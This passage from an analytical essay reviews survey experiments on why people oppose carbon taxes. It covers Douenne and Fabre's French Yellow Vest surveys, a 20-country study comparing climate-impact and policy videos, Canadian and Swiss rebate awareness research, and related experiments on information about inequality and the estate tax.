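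In *A discourse analysis of yellow-vest resistance against carbon taxes*, Mehleb, Kallis and Zografos (2021) had protesters rank 49 statements against one another. This method identifies distinct points of view but does not measure how many people hold them. They found four, ranging from a critique of capitalism to concern for household incomes. All four included demands that the rich pay for the transition, that the government consult people more, and that it spend the tax revenue only on the transition.

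The government had given them grounds for each complaint. The environment minister had said the money would fund the energy transition, but most of it went into the general budget. In the same month as the last increase, the government replaced the wealth tax with a milder tax on property. It also began raising the tax on diesel, which protesters said poorer drivers depended on. The protesters were broadly right about who bore the actual tax. The economist Thomas Douenne calculated that the fuel tax increases of 2016 to 2018 took 2.6 times as large a share of income from the poorest tenth of households as from the richest tenth, while the accompanying tax cuts mainly favoured high earners.

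Hardship mattered too. The sociologist Pierre Blavier studied the occupied roundabouts and the household budgets of the people on them. In *Fieldwork in a roundabout*, a review of Blavier's book, Gidon (2023) writes that the protesters' sense of a direct threat to their way of life is key to understanding them. An accurate account of climate change would not have changed what the tax cost somebody with a long drive to work and little money left at the end of the month.

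### A tax that would have left most people better off

Economists proposed to address the complaint about fairness by giving the money back. In February and March 2019, during the protests, Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, presented such a proposal to 3,002 people representative of the French population. The proposal, a carbon tax with dividend, would raise the tax by €50 a ton and pay every adult €110 a year. Respondents read that petrol would cost €0.11 more per litre, diesel €0.13 more, gas 13% more and heating oil 15% more.

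Only 10% approved, 70% disapproved, and the rest did not know or would not answer. Douenne and Fabre then compared what people expected with estimates based on official surveys of household spending and travel.

| | What respondents thought | What Douenne and Fabre estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Own household | 14% expected to gain, 22% expected no change | 70% would gain |
| Average effect per year, adjusted for household size | Loss of €89 | Gain of €24 |
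| Poorest households | 19% thought they would benefit, 60% thought not | They would gain the most on average |
| Pollution and climate change | 17% thought the tax would be effective, 66% thought not | French emissions would fall by 0.8% |

A household of two adults receives €220 a year. If petrol is the only taxed fuel it buys, it breaks even at 220 ÷ 0.11 = 2,000 litres. At 7 litres per 100 kilometres, that is more than 28,000 kilometres of driving, nearly twice what the average household in the survey drove.

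If the couple heated a 100-square-metre home with gas, they would pay about €134 more a year, according to the formula Douenne and Fabre used to estimate heating costs. That would leave €86 for petrol, so they would break even at about 780 litres, or 11,000 kilometres, which is less than average. With heating oil, they would pay about €231 more and lose money even if they bought no petrol. Most households still gain because roughly half heat with neither gas nor oil (electricity was exempt from the tax) and a quarter drive 4,000 kilometres or less.

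A family therefore can't easily tell whether it would gain, and some poor families would have lost a lot. Douenne found that even with equal payments, a quarter of households in the poorest tenth would have lost more than €32 a year from the 2016–2018 increases, again adjusted for household size. Much of this depended on where households lived and how they heated their homes. The "70% would gain" figure also covers only money. A family that makes fewer trips because petrol is more expensive spends less, so it appears better off even though it has lost those trips. When Douenne and Fabre assumed that nobody cut back on fuel, 77% of respondents still underestimated how well they would do.

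Some of the mistakes were obvious. In *French Attitudes on Climate Change, Carbon Taxation and other Climate Policies*, a companion paper on the same survey, Douenne and Fabre report that 30% of people who used neither gas nor heating oil thought they would lose from a tax on those fuels with the revenue shared out equally. Even people who were sure the government would keep the money should have expected no change, unless they thought the tax would raise other prices they paid.

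It is less clear that respondents were wrong to believe the tax would not work. They judged quite accurately how much people would cut their driving if fuel prices rose. A 0.8% cut in French emissions is about 0.01% of world emissions. Respondents who answered "no" when asked whether the tax would fight climate change may have understood the policy and thought its effect too small.

The sample rejected the carbon tax with dividend despite widespread concern about the climate. Among respondents, 72% knew that humans cause climate change and 65% expected its consequences to be grave or worse if nobody acted. About 70% wanted stricter standards for new buildings and vehicles, and as many wanted a tax on aviation fuel. The problems respondents most often selected were that the carbon tax would penalise rural households (47%), was a pretext for raising taxes (43%) and would not reduce pollution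 (37%).

Support also depended heavily on when and how researchers asked. In July 2018, 48% of French people thought a higher carbon tax desirable. The fall by early 2019 resembles the effect of the campaign in Washington State, although France had a protest movement rather than a referendum campaign. Later in their own survey, Douenne and Fabre asked again, without mentioning prices, about a carbon tax with the revenue returned to all households, and 37% approved. But returning the money was the least popular of the nine uses they offered. People preferred spending it on green transport, which is close to what the protesters had asked for, or on lower value added tax.

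### Measuring what a belief does

People who expected to gain from the tax were more likely to accept it, but the expectation may not have been the cause, because people who dislike a tax may convince themselves that it will cost them money. To test whether the expectation affected acceptance, Douenne and Fabre needed what economists call an *instrument*, something that changed people's expectations but had no other connection with their opinion of the tax.

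Their main instrument was random eligibility for the dividend. They described a second version of the policy that would pay only adults below an income cut-off, which they varied to cover the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Someone at the 35th percentile of income was equally likely to read about the 30% version, which excluded them, or the 40% version, which paid them €270 a year. People at that income who read the two versions have the same politics on average, so if more of the eligible ones accept the policy, the likely reason is the prospect of the money.

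A calculation with invented numbers shows how this yields the effect of a belief. Suppose that eligibility raises the share of people who expect not to lose from 30% to 50%, and raises acceptance from 35% to 45%. Eligibility has changed the expectations of 20 people in every 100 and led 10 to accept the policy. Dividing 10 by 20 gives 0.5, so acceptance rose by 50 percentage points among people whose expectation changed.

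Douenne and Fabre found about fifty points with the real data. They got a similar result from a second instrument, a message telling two thirds of respondents whether a household like theirs would probably win or lose. Households with estimated gains just above and just below zero are nearly identical but received opposite messages, so a difference in their answers comes from the message.

The instrument for beliefs about whether the tax would work was randomly assigned information. Just before the question about this, some respondents read that scientists agree a carbon tax would be effective in reducing pollution. Being convinced that the tax would work raised support for it by about 40 points.

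"Acceptance" here means not answering "no", so it includes people who were unsure. For outright approval, the effect of expecting to gain was closer to 35 points. People who just miss the cut-off for a payment may also resent the rule as unfair, so part of the 50-point effect may be due to fairness rather than money. The estimate for effectiveness is much less certain. In the 2020 version it was 48 points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 93, because the information had changed so few people's beliefs.

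### Why the information did so little

The sentence about scientific agreement raised the share of respondents who thought the tax might work by only four to six percentage points. Explaining that the policy would help the poor and cost the rich had no overall effect on whether people believed this. Douenne and Fabre suggest that people see the tax as a heavier burden on the poor, see an equal payment to everyone as neutral, and wrongly conclude that the two together must hurt the poor.

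They also tested information about the danger. At the start of the survey, some respondents read about rising temperatures and the expected impacts of climate change, and some read that fine particles kill 48,000 people a year in France. Neither text noticeably changed beliefs about the causes and consequences of climate change. Most respondents were already worried, so a few paragraphs could do little to worry them further.

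Information can therefore have little effect on support even when the belief it targets has a large effect. A message's effect on support is roughly the share of people whose belief it changes multiplied by the effect of the changed belief. If a message convinces five people in a hundred that the tax works, and each of them becomes 40 points more likely to support it, support rises by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. Reynolds and colleagues found a gain of the same order, four points, when they pooled experiments on evidence that a policy works.

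The personal forecast was stronger. Of the people who had expected to lose and then read that they would probably win, 12% agreed that they would gain, 18% said they would be unaffected, and 70% still expected to lose. If the message caused all of that movement, and half of the 30% who changed their answers came to accept the policy, acceptance in this group rose by about 15 percentage points. That is an upper limit, since some people change their answers whenever they are asked again.

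In 2020 Douenne and Fabre also estimated that approval would reach 90% if everybody believed the policy was effective and fair to the poor, and every household that would gain knew it. This estimate goes far beyond the evidence, because the 50- and 40-point effects come from the minority whose beliefs changed, and those people were probably more open to the tax to begin with. In the abstract of the published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), Douenne and Fabre write only that changing beliefs "can substantially increase support".

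### Motivated reasoning or distrust

People were much more likely to accept a personal forecast when it was bad news. About 81% of those who had expected to gain accepted a forecast that they would probably lose, while 12% of those who had expected to lose accepted a forecast that they would probably gain. Douenne and Fabre had told everyone that the forecast was right in five cases out of six.

In 2020 they attributed this mainly to motivated reasoning, in which people look for faults in evidence against their view but not in evidence for it. Here, people who already thought the tax was bad would underestimate their own gain from it. Two patterns support this explanation. When the forecast contradicted what people had expected, those who already approved of the tax were about 16 percentage points more likely to correct themselves than those who rejected it. Active members of the Yellow Vests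 were 17 points less likely to do so than opponents of the movement.

But a sensible person who distrusts the source would also respond in this lopsided way. If a car dealer says a used car is a bargain, a buyer discounts the claim because the dealer would say so anyway. If the same dealer admits that the gearbox is failing, the buyer believes it at once. Respondents had read that "the government studies" the reform, at a time when many people thought the last carbon tax had been a pretext. They would expect to hear good news about a new one whether or not it was true.

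Uncertainty alone could have a similar effect. Suppose the forecast is right five times out of six, both for people who will gain and for people who will lose. Someone who starts out thinking they have a 10% chance of gaining has odds of 1 to 9. A forecast that they will gain multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 9, which is about a 36% chance. They have updated as much as they should and still expect to lose.

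Douenne and Fabre reply to the last point. For households with a large predicted gain or loss, the forecast was right in 99% of cases, but only 11% of the pessimists in that group accepted good news. These people were therefore wrong, rather than aware of something about their own finances that the researchers had missed. But this does not show that they reasoned badly, because they had read "five cases out of six" like everybody else and could not know that their own forecast was nearly certain.

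The figure for bad news is also imprecise. Few people expected to gain, and only about 33 of them then read that they would lose, going by the percentages in the article's appendix. The true share who accept bad news could be anywhere from 65% to 91%. That is still far above 12%, so the imbalance is real, though it may arise because optimists were less sure of their expectations than pessimists were.

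Education might have helped to separate the explanations. The gap between supporters and opponents of the tax widened with education because educated supporters took in the forecasts better. Douenne and Fabre read their data as support for the argument, made by some psychologists, that educated people are better at motivated reasoning because they can find more excuses. But educated opponents took in the forecasts about as well as other opponents, and one would expect them to have done worse if schooling had taught them to explain the evidence away.

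By 2022 the authors had become more cautious. In the published abstract, they call the pattern "consistent with distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning", which seems right. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because the Yellow Vests were both the firmest opponents of the tax and unusually distrustful of the government.

The difference matters for efforts to inform the public. If people reject good news because they dislike the policy, better facts will do little, and a trusted messenger may not do much more. If they reject it because they doubt the government, the remedy is to give them grounds for trust, for instance by paying the dividend before raising the tax. This survey did not test a trusted messenger, or early payment, since the dividend was only a promise. Another study offers weak evidence that people's experience of government matters. *Analysis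 of the determinants of support and participation in carbon tax riots*, a survey of more than 1,000 people in French cities, found less support for the Yellow Vests among people who were satisfied with public services. This is a correlation, and those people may be content in other ways too.

Douenne and Fabre nevertheless recommend an information campaign, and in the companion paper they include climate science in it. Their reason is that respondents who knew more about climate change supported climate policies more. Their own experiment is less encouraging, since randomly assigned facts about climate change barely changed anyone's views. A long campaign could do more than a paragraph in a questionnaire, but it would still have to tell people who gets the money, and they have reason to doubt what they are told.

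### Britain in 2000 and Ecuador in 2019

In September 2000 British hauliers and farmers blockaded refineries and fuel depots, and filling stations ran out of fuel within days. Governments had raised fuel duty faster than inflation for most of the 1990s, partly on environmental grounds, and taxes made up about three quarters of the price of petrol. As in France, the protest followed a rise in oil prices. The government refused to make concessions during the blockade but announced a fuel duty freeze and some tax cuts that November.

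This protest is hard to explain by ignorance. Hauliers know exactly what they spend on diesel, and British hauliers were competing with foreign ones who bought cheaper fuel abroad. Nobody had offered them a dividend, so they could not have misjudged its value. They were defending their livelihoods against a cost they understood, and many drivers who had never studied the duty sympathised with them.

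Ecuador's protests of October 2019 began when President Lenín Moreno ended fuel subsidies as part of a programme agreed with the International Monetary Fund. The price of diesel more than doubled overnight. Transport workers went on strike, indigenous organisations led mass marches on the capital, and Moreno withdrew the decree within two weeks. Richer households use more fuel and had received more of the subsidy in dollars, so a government could in principle have ended it and used the savings to leave the poor better off. But bus fares and food prices rose immediately, and the government's aid was small and reached only some families. Hardship explains much of the anger, and some of the rest came from a sense that ordinary people were paying for a deal with foreign lenders.

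France comes closest to a case of mistaken beliefs about who loses, but those mistakes concerned a hypothetical dividend described in a questionnaire. Comparing protests also has the weakness of leaving out tax increases that nobody protested. The French carbon tax had already risen more than sixfold, with the same unfair incidence and no dividend, before high fuel prices in autumn led people to protest at roundabouts.

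## Experiments that explain climate change or climate policy

The French respondents who read about climate change or a carbon tax saw only a few sentences, during a revolt against such a tax. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment that directly compares information about the danger with information about the policy. Its sample was 40,680 people, surveyed between March 2021 and March 2022 in 20 countries that together produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

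The study randomly assigned respondents to four groups. The control group saw no video. The other three groups, of roughly 9,500 people each, watched a video about the impacts of climate change, a video about three climate policies, or both.

The impacts video lasted two to three minutes and used examples from the viewer's own country, such as worse heatwaves, more frequent forest fires and land at risk of permanent flooding. The policy video lasted five minutes and covered a ban on new combustion-engine cars by 2030, a debt-financed programme of green infrastructure, and a carbon tax with dividend. It covered drawbacks as well as benefits. Viewers heard that electric cars may cost more and have a shorter range, that polluting industries would lose jobs, and that the tax would add about 40 cents to a gallon of petrol in the United States or €0.10 to a litre in France. They also heard that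 every adult would receive an equal payment, so people on low incomes would on average get back more than they paid.

### What each video changed

People who saw the impacts video worried more about climate change and understood its causes better. They were more willing to change their own habits and to sign a petition calling for immediate action, and they pledged a larger share of a $100 prize they might win to a charity that fights deforestation. But their support for the three policies barely changed, and the change was statistically significant in very few individual countries.

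The policy video, by contrast, did not lead people to donate or sign, but it raised support for the carbon tax with dividend in every country except Mexico, by an average of 27% relative to the control group. The table gives this change in percentage points.

| | Support in control group | Relative rise | Rise in points | Support after policy video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries, at the average rise | 37% | 27% | 10 | 47% |
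| Middle-income countries, at the average rise | 59% | 27% | 16 | 75% |
| Germany (largest relative rise) | 27% | 55% | 15 | 42% |
| China (smallest relative rise) | 79% | 11% | 9 | 88% |

The 16-point figure for middle-income countries is probably too high, since the video had less effect where support was already high, as in China. The samples in those countries were also made up of internet users, mostly urban and better off than average.

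In high-income countries, support for the tax was still just short of a majority after people watched a clear five-minute explanation with no opposing argument. Watching both videos raised support by about 12 points, which would bring it to 49%. But on most policies in the survey, about a third of respondents were neither for nor against, so at 47% or 49%, supporters would comfortably outnumber opponents.

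Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also describe the rise as equal to 62% of the share who opposed the tax, but this doesn't mean the video converted most opponents. In high-income countries, 37% were in favour and about a third were neutral, so roughly 30% were opposed, and a rise of 10 points equals a third of that share. Some of the new supporters had probably been neutral. The 62% is an average across countries, and places with very few opponents, such as China, probably raise it.

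Support for the other two policies rose less. The policy video on its own clearly raised support for the car ban in only seven countries. Support rose least for the infrastructure programme, which 58% of people in high-income countries already supported.

For all three policies, the effect of showing both videos was about equal to the sum of their separate effects. If people multiplied the size of the danger by the effectiveness of the remedy, the combination should have had a larger effect. Perhaps people do not reason this way, or perhaps the warning changed their estimate of the danger too little for the difference to be visible, since most of them were already worried.

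The impacts video made all three policies seem fairer, even though it never mentioned them. Support for the policies barely rose, which is puzzling because perceived fairness and support were strongly correlated (0.89) among respondents overall.

### The beliefs that go with support

Differences between supporters and opponents help explain why the policy video worked better. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in support for the three policies each belief accounts for.

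| Belief | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| The policies would reduce emissions or pollution | 24% |
| My own household would lose | 15% |
| People on low incomes would lose | 8% |
| The policies would be good for the economy | 4% |
| I worry about the consequences of climate change | 4% |
| I will suffer from climate change | 4% |
| Climate change is real and humans cause it | 2% |
| I trust the government | 2% |

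The top three beliefs are about the policy, and together they account for nearly half of the variation. Without the beliefs, characteristics such as age, income, education, political leaning, car use and country together explain only 17%.

Knowledge of climate change only weakly predicted support for the policies, and not because respondents were all well informed. About half of those in high-income countries thought that halving emissions would be enough to stop global warming, and most people expected climate change to cause more volcanic eruptions.

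The low figure for worry is limited evidence about whether worry affects support. About three quarters or more of respondents in every country agreed that climate change is an important problem, and an opinion that nearly everybody shares cannot explain much disagreement, even if it matters a great deal. The experiment is better evidence, because the impacts video increased worry but barely changed support. However, it tested a small increase in worry among populations that were already quite worried, so it cannot show how people would respond to learning of a danger they had hardly heard of.

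Trust in the government also explains surprisingly little, given how many French protesters called the fuel tax a pretext. The other rows may include some of the effect of distrust, because someone who doubts the government will expect the tax to fail and their own household to lose money, and the calculation then attributes their opposition to those expectations.

These figures are all correlations, and motivated reasoning could produce them. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested for this by paying about 1,000 Americans for correct answers. The money hardly affected what people said about the policies, or how strongly their answers correlated with their support for them. So respondents were probably not just giving answers that suited their views, though motivated reasoning may still have shaped what they sincerely believed.

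The videos provide firmer evidence. The policy video changed the beliefs at the top of the table, whereas the impacts video did not. The share of people who thought that low earners would gain from the carbon tax with dividend rose from 30% in the control group to 47% among those who saw the policy video, though more than half of these viewers still did not accept what they had just heard. In the French survey, a written explanation that the policy would help the poor had no overall effect on whether people believed it. A video with worked figures may explain better than a sentence does, and most of the video's viewers were not living through a protest about the tax.

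Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also checked whether the changes in belief were large enough to account for the changes in support. They were large enough for the car ban and the infrastructure programme. They accounted less well for the change in support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people have another concern about the tax that the survey did not measure.

### How far an explanation spreads

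The policy video raised support for some measures it had not covered, but mainly those similar to the ones it had. Viewers became more favourable to carbon taxes with other uses of the revenue, a tax on flights and a ban on polluting cars in city centres, but not to compulsory insulation of buildings. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude that people do not readily apply what they learn about one policy to another. They also conclude that respondents were not merely trying to please the researchers, since they would then have approved of every green policy. However, support for insulation may simply have had less room to rise, as it was already 66% in high-income countries.

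Support for a tax on fossil fuels with no payment to households also rose, by around 20% of the control group's level, or about seven percentage points in high-income countries, even though the argument that a carbon tax benefits the poor depends on that payment. These viewers may have learned that such taxes reduce emissions, or they may have come to feel more positive about carbon taxes in general. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

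Support for a carbon tax varied by up to 25 percentage points depending on how the questionnaire said the revenue would be used, while the video made a difference of 10 points. Among people in high-income countries who had not seen the video, 38% supported a tax that paid every household equally, 54% supported one that paid the poorest, and 63% supported one that funded environmental infrastructure. These figures probably overstate how many people would vote for such a tax, since Washington's voters rejected a carbon fee that would have funded green projects.

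### Rebates that people already receive

In surveys about hypothetical carbon taxes, support is usually higher when the revenue is returned to the public. LMU Munich's *Support for carbon pricing higher than expected* (2024) reports that most of a representative sample of 1,100 Germans would accept carbon pricing in return for a direct payment, but not if the revenue went into the general budget. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Revenue distribution increases public acceptance of carbon pricing* reports a similar conclusion from a 2024 meta-analysis of such surveys.

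Research on rebates that people actually received is less encouraging. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, the only countries that had such rebates at the time. In Canada, they surveyed the same people up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the federal carbon charge and its rebate began. Support in Ontario ended within two percentage points of its starting level. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, to 32%.

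Many Canadians did not know they had received the federal rebate, which was paid as a credit on income tax returns. In July 2019, after the rebates had gone out, 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly said they had received one. More than a tenth of respondents in Alberta and British Columbia, which had no federal rebate, mistakenly thought they had received one. The average household in the Ontario sample had received 217 Canadian dollars, but the average guess was 149. In Saskatchewan the figures were 444 and 268.

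Switzerland returns about two thirds of the revenue from its carbon tax to businesses and residents, and residents receive their share as a discount on their health insurance. After more than ten years of rebates, only 12% of the 1,050 people surveyed in December 2019 knew that most of the money went back to the public, and 85% did not know that they received the discount, which was worth 5.35 francs a month.

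Because awareness of the rebate was low, researchers could test the effect of telling a random half of respondents about money they were already getting. The Canadian version took place in November and December 2019, with 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan. Half of them saw a mock-up of their own tax return that prominently displayed their true rebate. They raised their estimates of what they had received, but their support for the carbon tax did not increase. They also became more likely to think that the rebate was less than the tax cost them, although officials estimated that 80% of households received more than they paid.

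This last effect was concentrated among supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax. The evidence for it is fairly weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 and the researchers examined several outcomes. The evidence that the information didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

In Switzerland, Mildenberger and colleagues asked half the respondents to find their health insurance form, then showed everyone in this group a sample form with the discount highlighted. Support for the existing tax rose by 0.19 on a four-point scale, among voters of both left-wing and right-wing parties but not centre parties. Support for a higher tax did not clearly change.

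### Why the results differ

The Swiss and 20-country results are closer in size than the usual descriptions of them imply. Mildenberger and colleagues call the Swiss effect modest, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues call it very small. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the rise from 37% to 47% in high-income countries after the policy video is between a fifth and a quarter.

The Swiss results also do not rule out that the information increases support for a higher tax. Each respondent answered about only one of two possible increases, which halved the sample for each. Support rose by 0.06 for the small increase and 0.11 for the large one, with a margin of error of about 0.19. These estimates are compatible with no effect and with one as large as the effect on the existing tax. Still, Carattini and colleagues found a similar pattern in Washington State, where support grew only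 for the existing carbon price.

Canada is the real exception. Measured support changed by −0.03 on a four-point scale, and the margin of error allows for a true increase of up to about 0.17. That upper limit converts to roughly five percentage points, half the policy video's effect in high-income countries. The Canadian experiment was small, but its size probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

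One difference is in what people learned. The policy video covered the price increase, the payment, the effect on emissions and the gain to the poor, while the Canadian mock-up showed only the size of the rebate. Somebody who had never thought about it might see $217, think of a year's petrol bills, and decide that the rebate could not cover the tax. This is a guess, but it would explain how people could learn that their rebate was bigger than they had thought and yet feel worse off.

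The political setting differed even more. The Canadian experiment came just after a federal election in which carbon pricing had been a prominent issue. By May 2020, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservative supporters. Conservatives were more likely to recall advertisements against the tax, and they underestimated their rebates more, even after seeing the true figure. Canadians in 2019 already supported or opposed their carbon tax, whereas respondents judging an imaginary tax have little to go on except the researcher's description.

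Mildenberger told the energy newsletter Volts, in *Do dividends make carbon taxes more popular?*, that many people will believe they are losing money as long as one side keeps dramatising the costs. The article adds that the sums are too small for people to notice over their party loyalty. That may be true of Canada, but small sums can't be the whole explanation, because learning about the even smaller Swiss discount did raise support.

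An explanation can persuade voters even when the parties disagree. The Washington State advertisements worked in the last days of an expensive campaign, even in precincts that leaned against the initiative. But voters may find it easier to change their minds about a ballot measure than about the central promise of a party they oppose.

Canada and Switzerland also delivered their rebates through paperwork, where households could easily miss them. A cheque might have raised support more than a line on a tax return. Canada later started paying households directly, but it still dropped the consumer carbon charge in 2025.

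### Larger tests of warnings

Since 2021, several research groups have pooled earlier experiments on climate messages or tested many messages at once on large samples. Most of these messages are about the danger of climate change, and their effects on policy support are small.

Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 396 results from 76 controlled experiments on Americans' climate attitudes. Climate Advocacy Lab, which summarises such research for campaigners, concludes from the study that support for climate policy is hard to change, and harder to change than beliefs about climate change.

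*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* had 10,527 participants, some of whom read that nearly all climate scientists think humans are changing the climate. This corrected their estimates of scientific agreement by almost half a standard deviation. Their own belief in climate change rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their worry by perhaps a twentieth. Their support for public action did not increase, at least directly. The message had a larger effect on people who had not seen it before, which is some reason to expect larger effects from warnings about a less familiar danger, though the gain was in beliefs rather than support for action.

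*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that the overall effects were relatively small and varied between places. Stressing scientific agreement increased policy support by 9% in Romania and reduced it by 5% in Canada. With so many combinations of country and message, a few results will look striking by chance, so neither figure is strong evidence.

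Respondents in that study could also score highly on "policy support" without agreeing to pay for anything. They rated nine statements, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which documents the data. One was about raising carbon taxes on fuels and another about taxing airlines, but others were about expanding public transport, wind and solar power, and charging stations, or about protecting forests.

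*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a further analysis covering 60 countries, found that a message designed to arouse negative emotions reduced policy support among conservatives more than among liberals. The difference was less than two points on a 100-point scale, which is too small to matter much to a campaigner.

The most careful test of well-known messages had more favourable results. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, after a journal had accepted their plan. Six strategies shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and worked about equally well on Democratic and Republican voters. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

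In some experiments, however, information about the danger did change policy views. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, looked at messages that present climate change as a threat to health. In four of the five experiments that compared such a message with a neutral one or none, readers became more supportive of government action or climate policies. But the review counts the studies in which support rose and does not measure by how much. Most of the studies also asked only whether the government should do more, or about a policy without giving a price. The review is therefore stronger evidence that worry leads people to favour action in general than that it leads them to accept a cost.

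### Larger tests of explanations

Explaining climate policy raised support less in a US experiment than in the 20-country study. The experiment, with nearly 2,700 Americans, tested videos that explained how carbon pricing works, corrected mistaken ideas about how many other people favour climate action, or did both. *The roles of social norms and economic reasoning*, an early summary of the results, reports that either kind of video raised support by around five percentage points, mostly among Democrats and Independents. This increase was half that in the 20-country study's high-income countries, and most of it had disappeared four months later.

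*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 short interventions on 31,324 Americans. A video about the same three policies as in the 20-country study was not among the most effective. The most effective message combined examples of successful climate campaigns with the emotional rewards of taking part, and increased actions such as signing up for newsletters or committing to attend marches by 10 points. Correcting people's beliefs about what climate change would cost their own household also increased these actions.

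These results are compatible with those of Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. Goldwert and colleagues measured what people would do for the cause rather than which policies they favoured, and in the 20-country study the policy video did not increase donations or signatures either. Warnings and encouragement seem to be better than explanations at recruiting activists, while explanations seem to be better at making a particular law acceptable to people who won't become activists.

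*Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support* (Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of support for carbon pricing itself, which was designed to avoid flattering results. Fifty-five research teams each designed an experiment and registered it in advance. The organisers then ran all 55 at the same time on American adults, with about 175 people in each group. *Fifty-five Crowd-Sourced Designs Assessing Carbon Pricing Support* (Holzknecht, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the aim was to measure real-world support, so the teams used measures such as money given to a group that campaigns for carbon pricing, or proof that someone had contacted a politician.

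On average, the interventions had a very small positive effect. For the 32 that mainly provided information, the average effect was 0.047 of a standard deviation, or roughly two percentage points on a question that divides people evenly, and the margin of error includes zero. Some interventions reduced support. The teams had expected larger effects from both their own designs and others'.

An average over 32 designs can hide an effective one, but with 175 people in a group, no single experiment could reliably detect even the 10-point gain from the 20-country study. Picking out the most successful designs afterwards would therefore mostly select chance results. The experiments also measured demanding outcomes, and a person may come to accept a tax without giving money to its supporters.

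*Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, the later version of the paper on the American video experiment, reports one more hopeful result. The average gain in support still faded, but among people who saw both the explanation and the correction about other people's views, strong opposition was still more than 20% lower several months later. That is a relative fall, so if 25% had been strongly opposed, about 20% would remain so. Most of the people who moved did not become lasting supporters. But the Yellow Vests were a minority too, and a government trying to keep a carbon tax may gain more from reducing strong opposition than from adding a little mild support.

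## Experiments that give people facts about inequality and taxes

Climate change could be a special case because it is slow, global and tied to party loyalty. Research on economic inequality can help test this, because researchers there have also told some people how serious a problem is and others how a measure against it works.

The top 1% of American families received 9% of pre-tax income in 1970 and 22.4% in 2012. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, support for reducing income differences has slipped slightly since the 1970s, even among people who call their own income below average. A standard economic model predicts instead that voters will demand more redistribution as the typical income falls further behind the average. Support may not have risen because people do not know how unequal incomes have become. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested this explanation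 in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, using about 10,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### Concern rose and policy views barely moved

Between January 2011 and August 2012, 3,741 people completed the main experiment. About half went straight to the questions. The rest first typed in their household income and saw what share of households earned less. They then saw what they would be earning if all incomes had grown equally since 1980. A chart showed that the American economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high, and they read that the estate tax, a federal tax on inheritances, affects only the largest 0.1% of estates. Kuziemko and colleagues deliberately presented a one-sided case because they wanted to see whether anything could change people's preferences.

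| | Control group | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 |
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12 |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74.0% | +5 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3 |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +36 |
| Would petition a senator to raise the estate tax | 23.4% | +6 |
| Trust the government most of the time or always | 15.8% | −3 |

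The rise in concern equaled more than a third of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Support for food stamps and for a tax credit for low-paid workers did not clearly change. Most people already wanted to tax millionaires more, so that support had limited room to rise. But the researchers also asked what share of income the richest 1% should pay in tax. The control group's average answer was 30%, which left plenty of room for an increase, and the information raised it by less than one percentage point.

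Information about the danger therefore had much the same effect here as in the climate experiments. The estate tax was the exception.

### Why the estate tax was different

Americans were badly misinformed about the estate tax. In an earlier survey, 49% thought most families had to pay it, and 82% wanted to abolish it. Kuziemko and colleagues asked a new control group what share of people leave estates that owe the tax. Given seven options, 12% chose correctly, slightly fewer than the 14% expected from random guessing. By contrast, 73% of Americans in a 2014 poll could identify the minimum wage.

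To find out what had changed people's minds, the researchers ran a further experiment with 1,777 people. One group saw only the original estate tax slide, which included a picture of a mansion and said the tax could help "level the playing field". Another group read four dry sentences on who pays the tax. In the control group, 21% wanted to raise the tax. The slide increased this share by 29 percentage points and the four sentences by 11.

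However, the dry text raised the share of correct answers by 38 points, compared with 32 for the slide. If the fact alone had changed people's views, the dry text should have raised support at least as much as the slide did. It raised support by 11 points, little more than a third of the slide's effect, so much of the famous result seems to come from the mansion and the appeal to fairness. Even so, 11 points is a large effect for four sentences, and larger than the effect of the whole inequality presentation on any other policy.

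The petition result also calls for caution. In the main experiment's control group, more people said they would petition for a higher estate tax than said they wanted one. The researchers asked only some respondents about the petition, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference suggests that some answers were careless. No one checked whether respondents sent their petitions.

### Distrust and a missing connection

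Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that distrust of the government kept people who worried more about inequality from wanting it to do more about the problem. About 89% of the sample agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. The information also reduced trust, perhaps because people blamed politicians for letting inequality grow.

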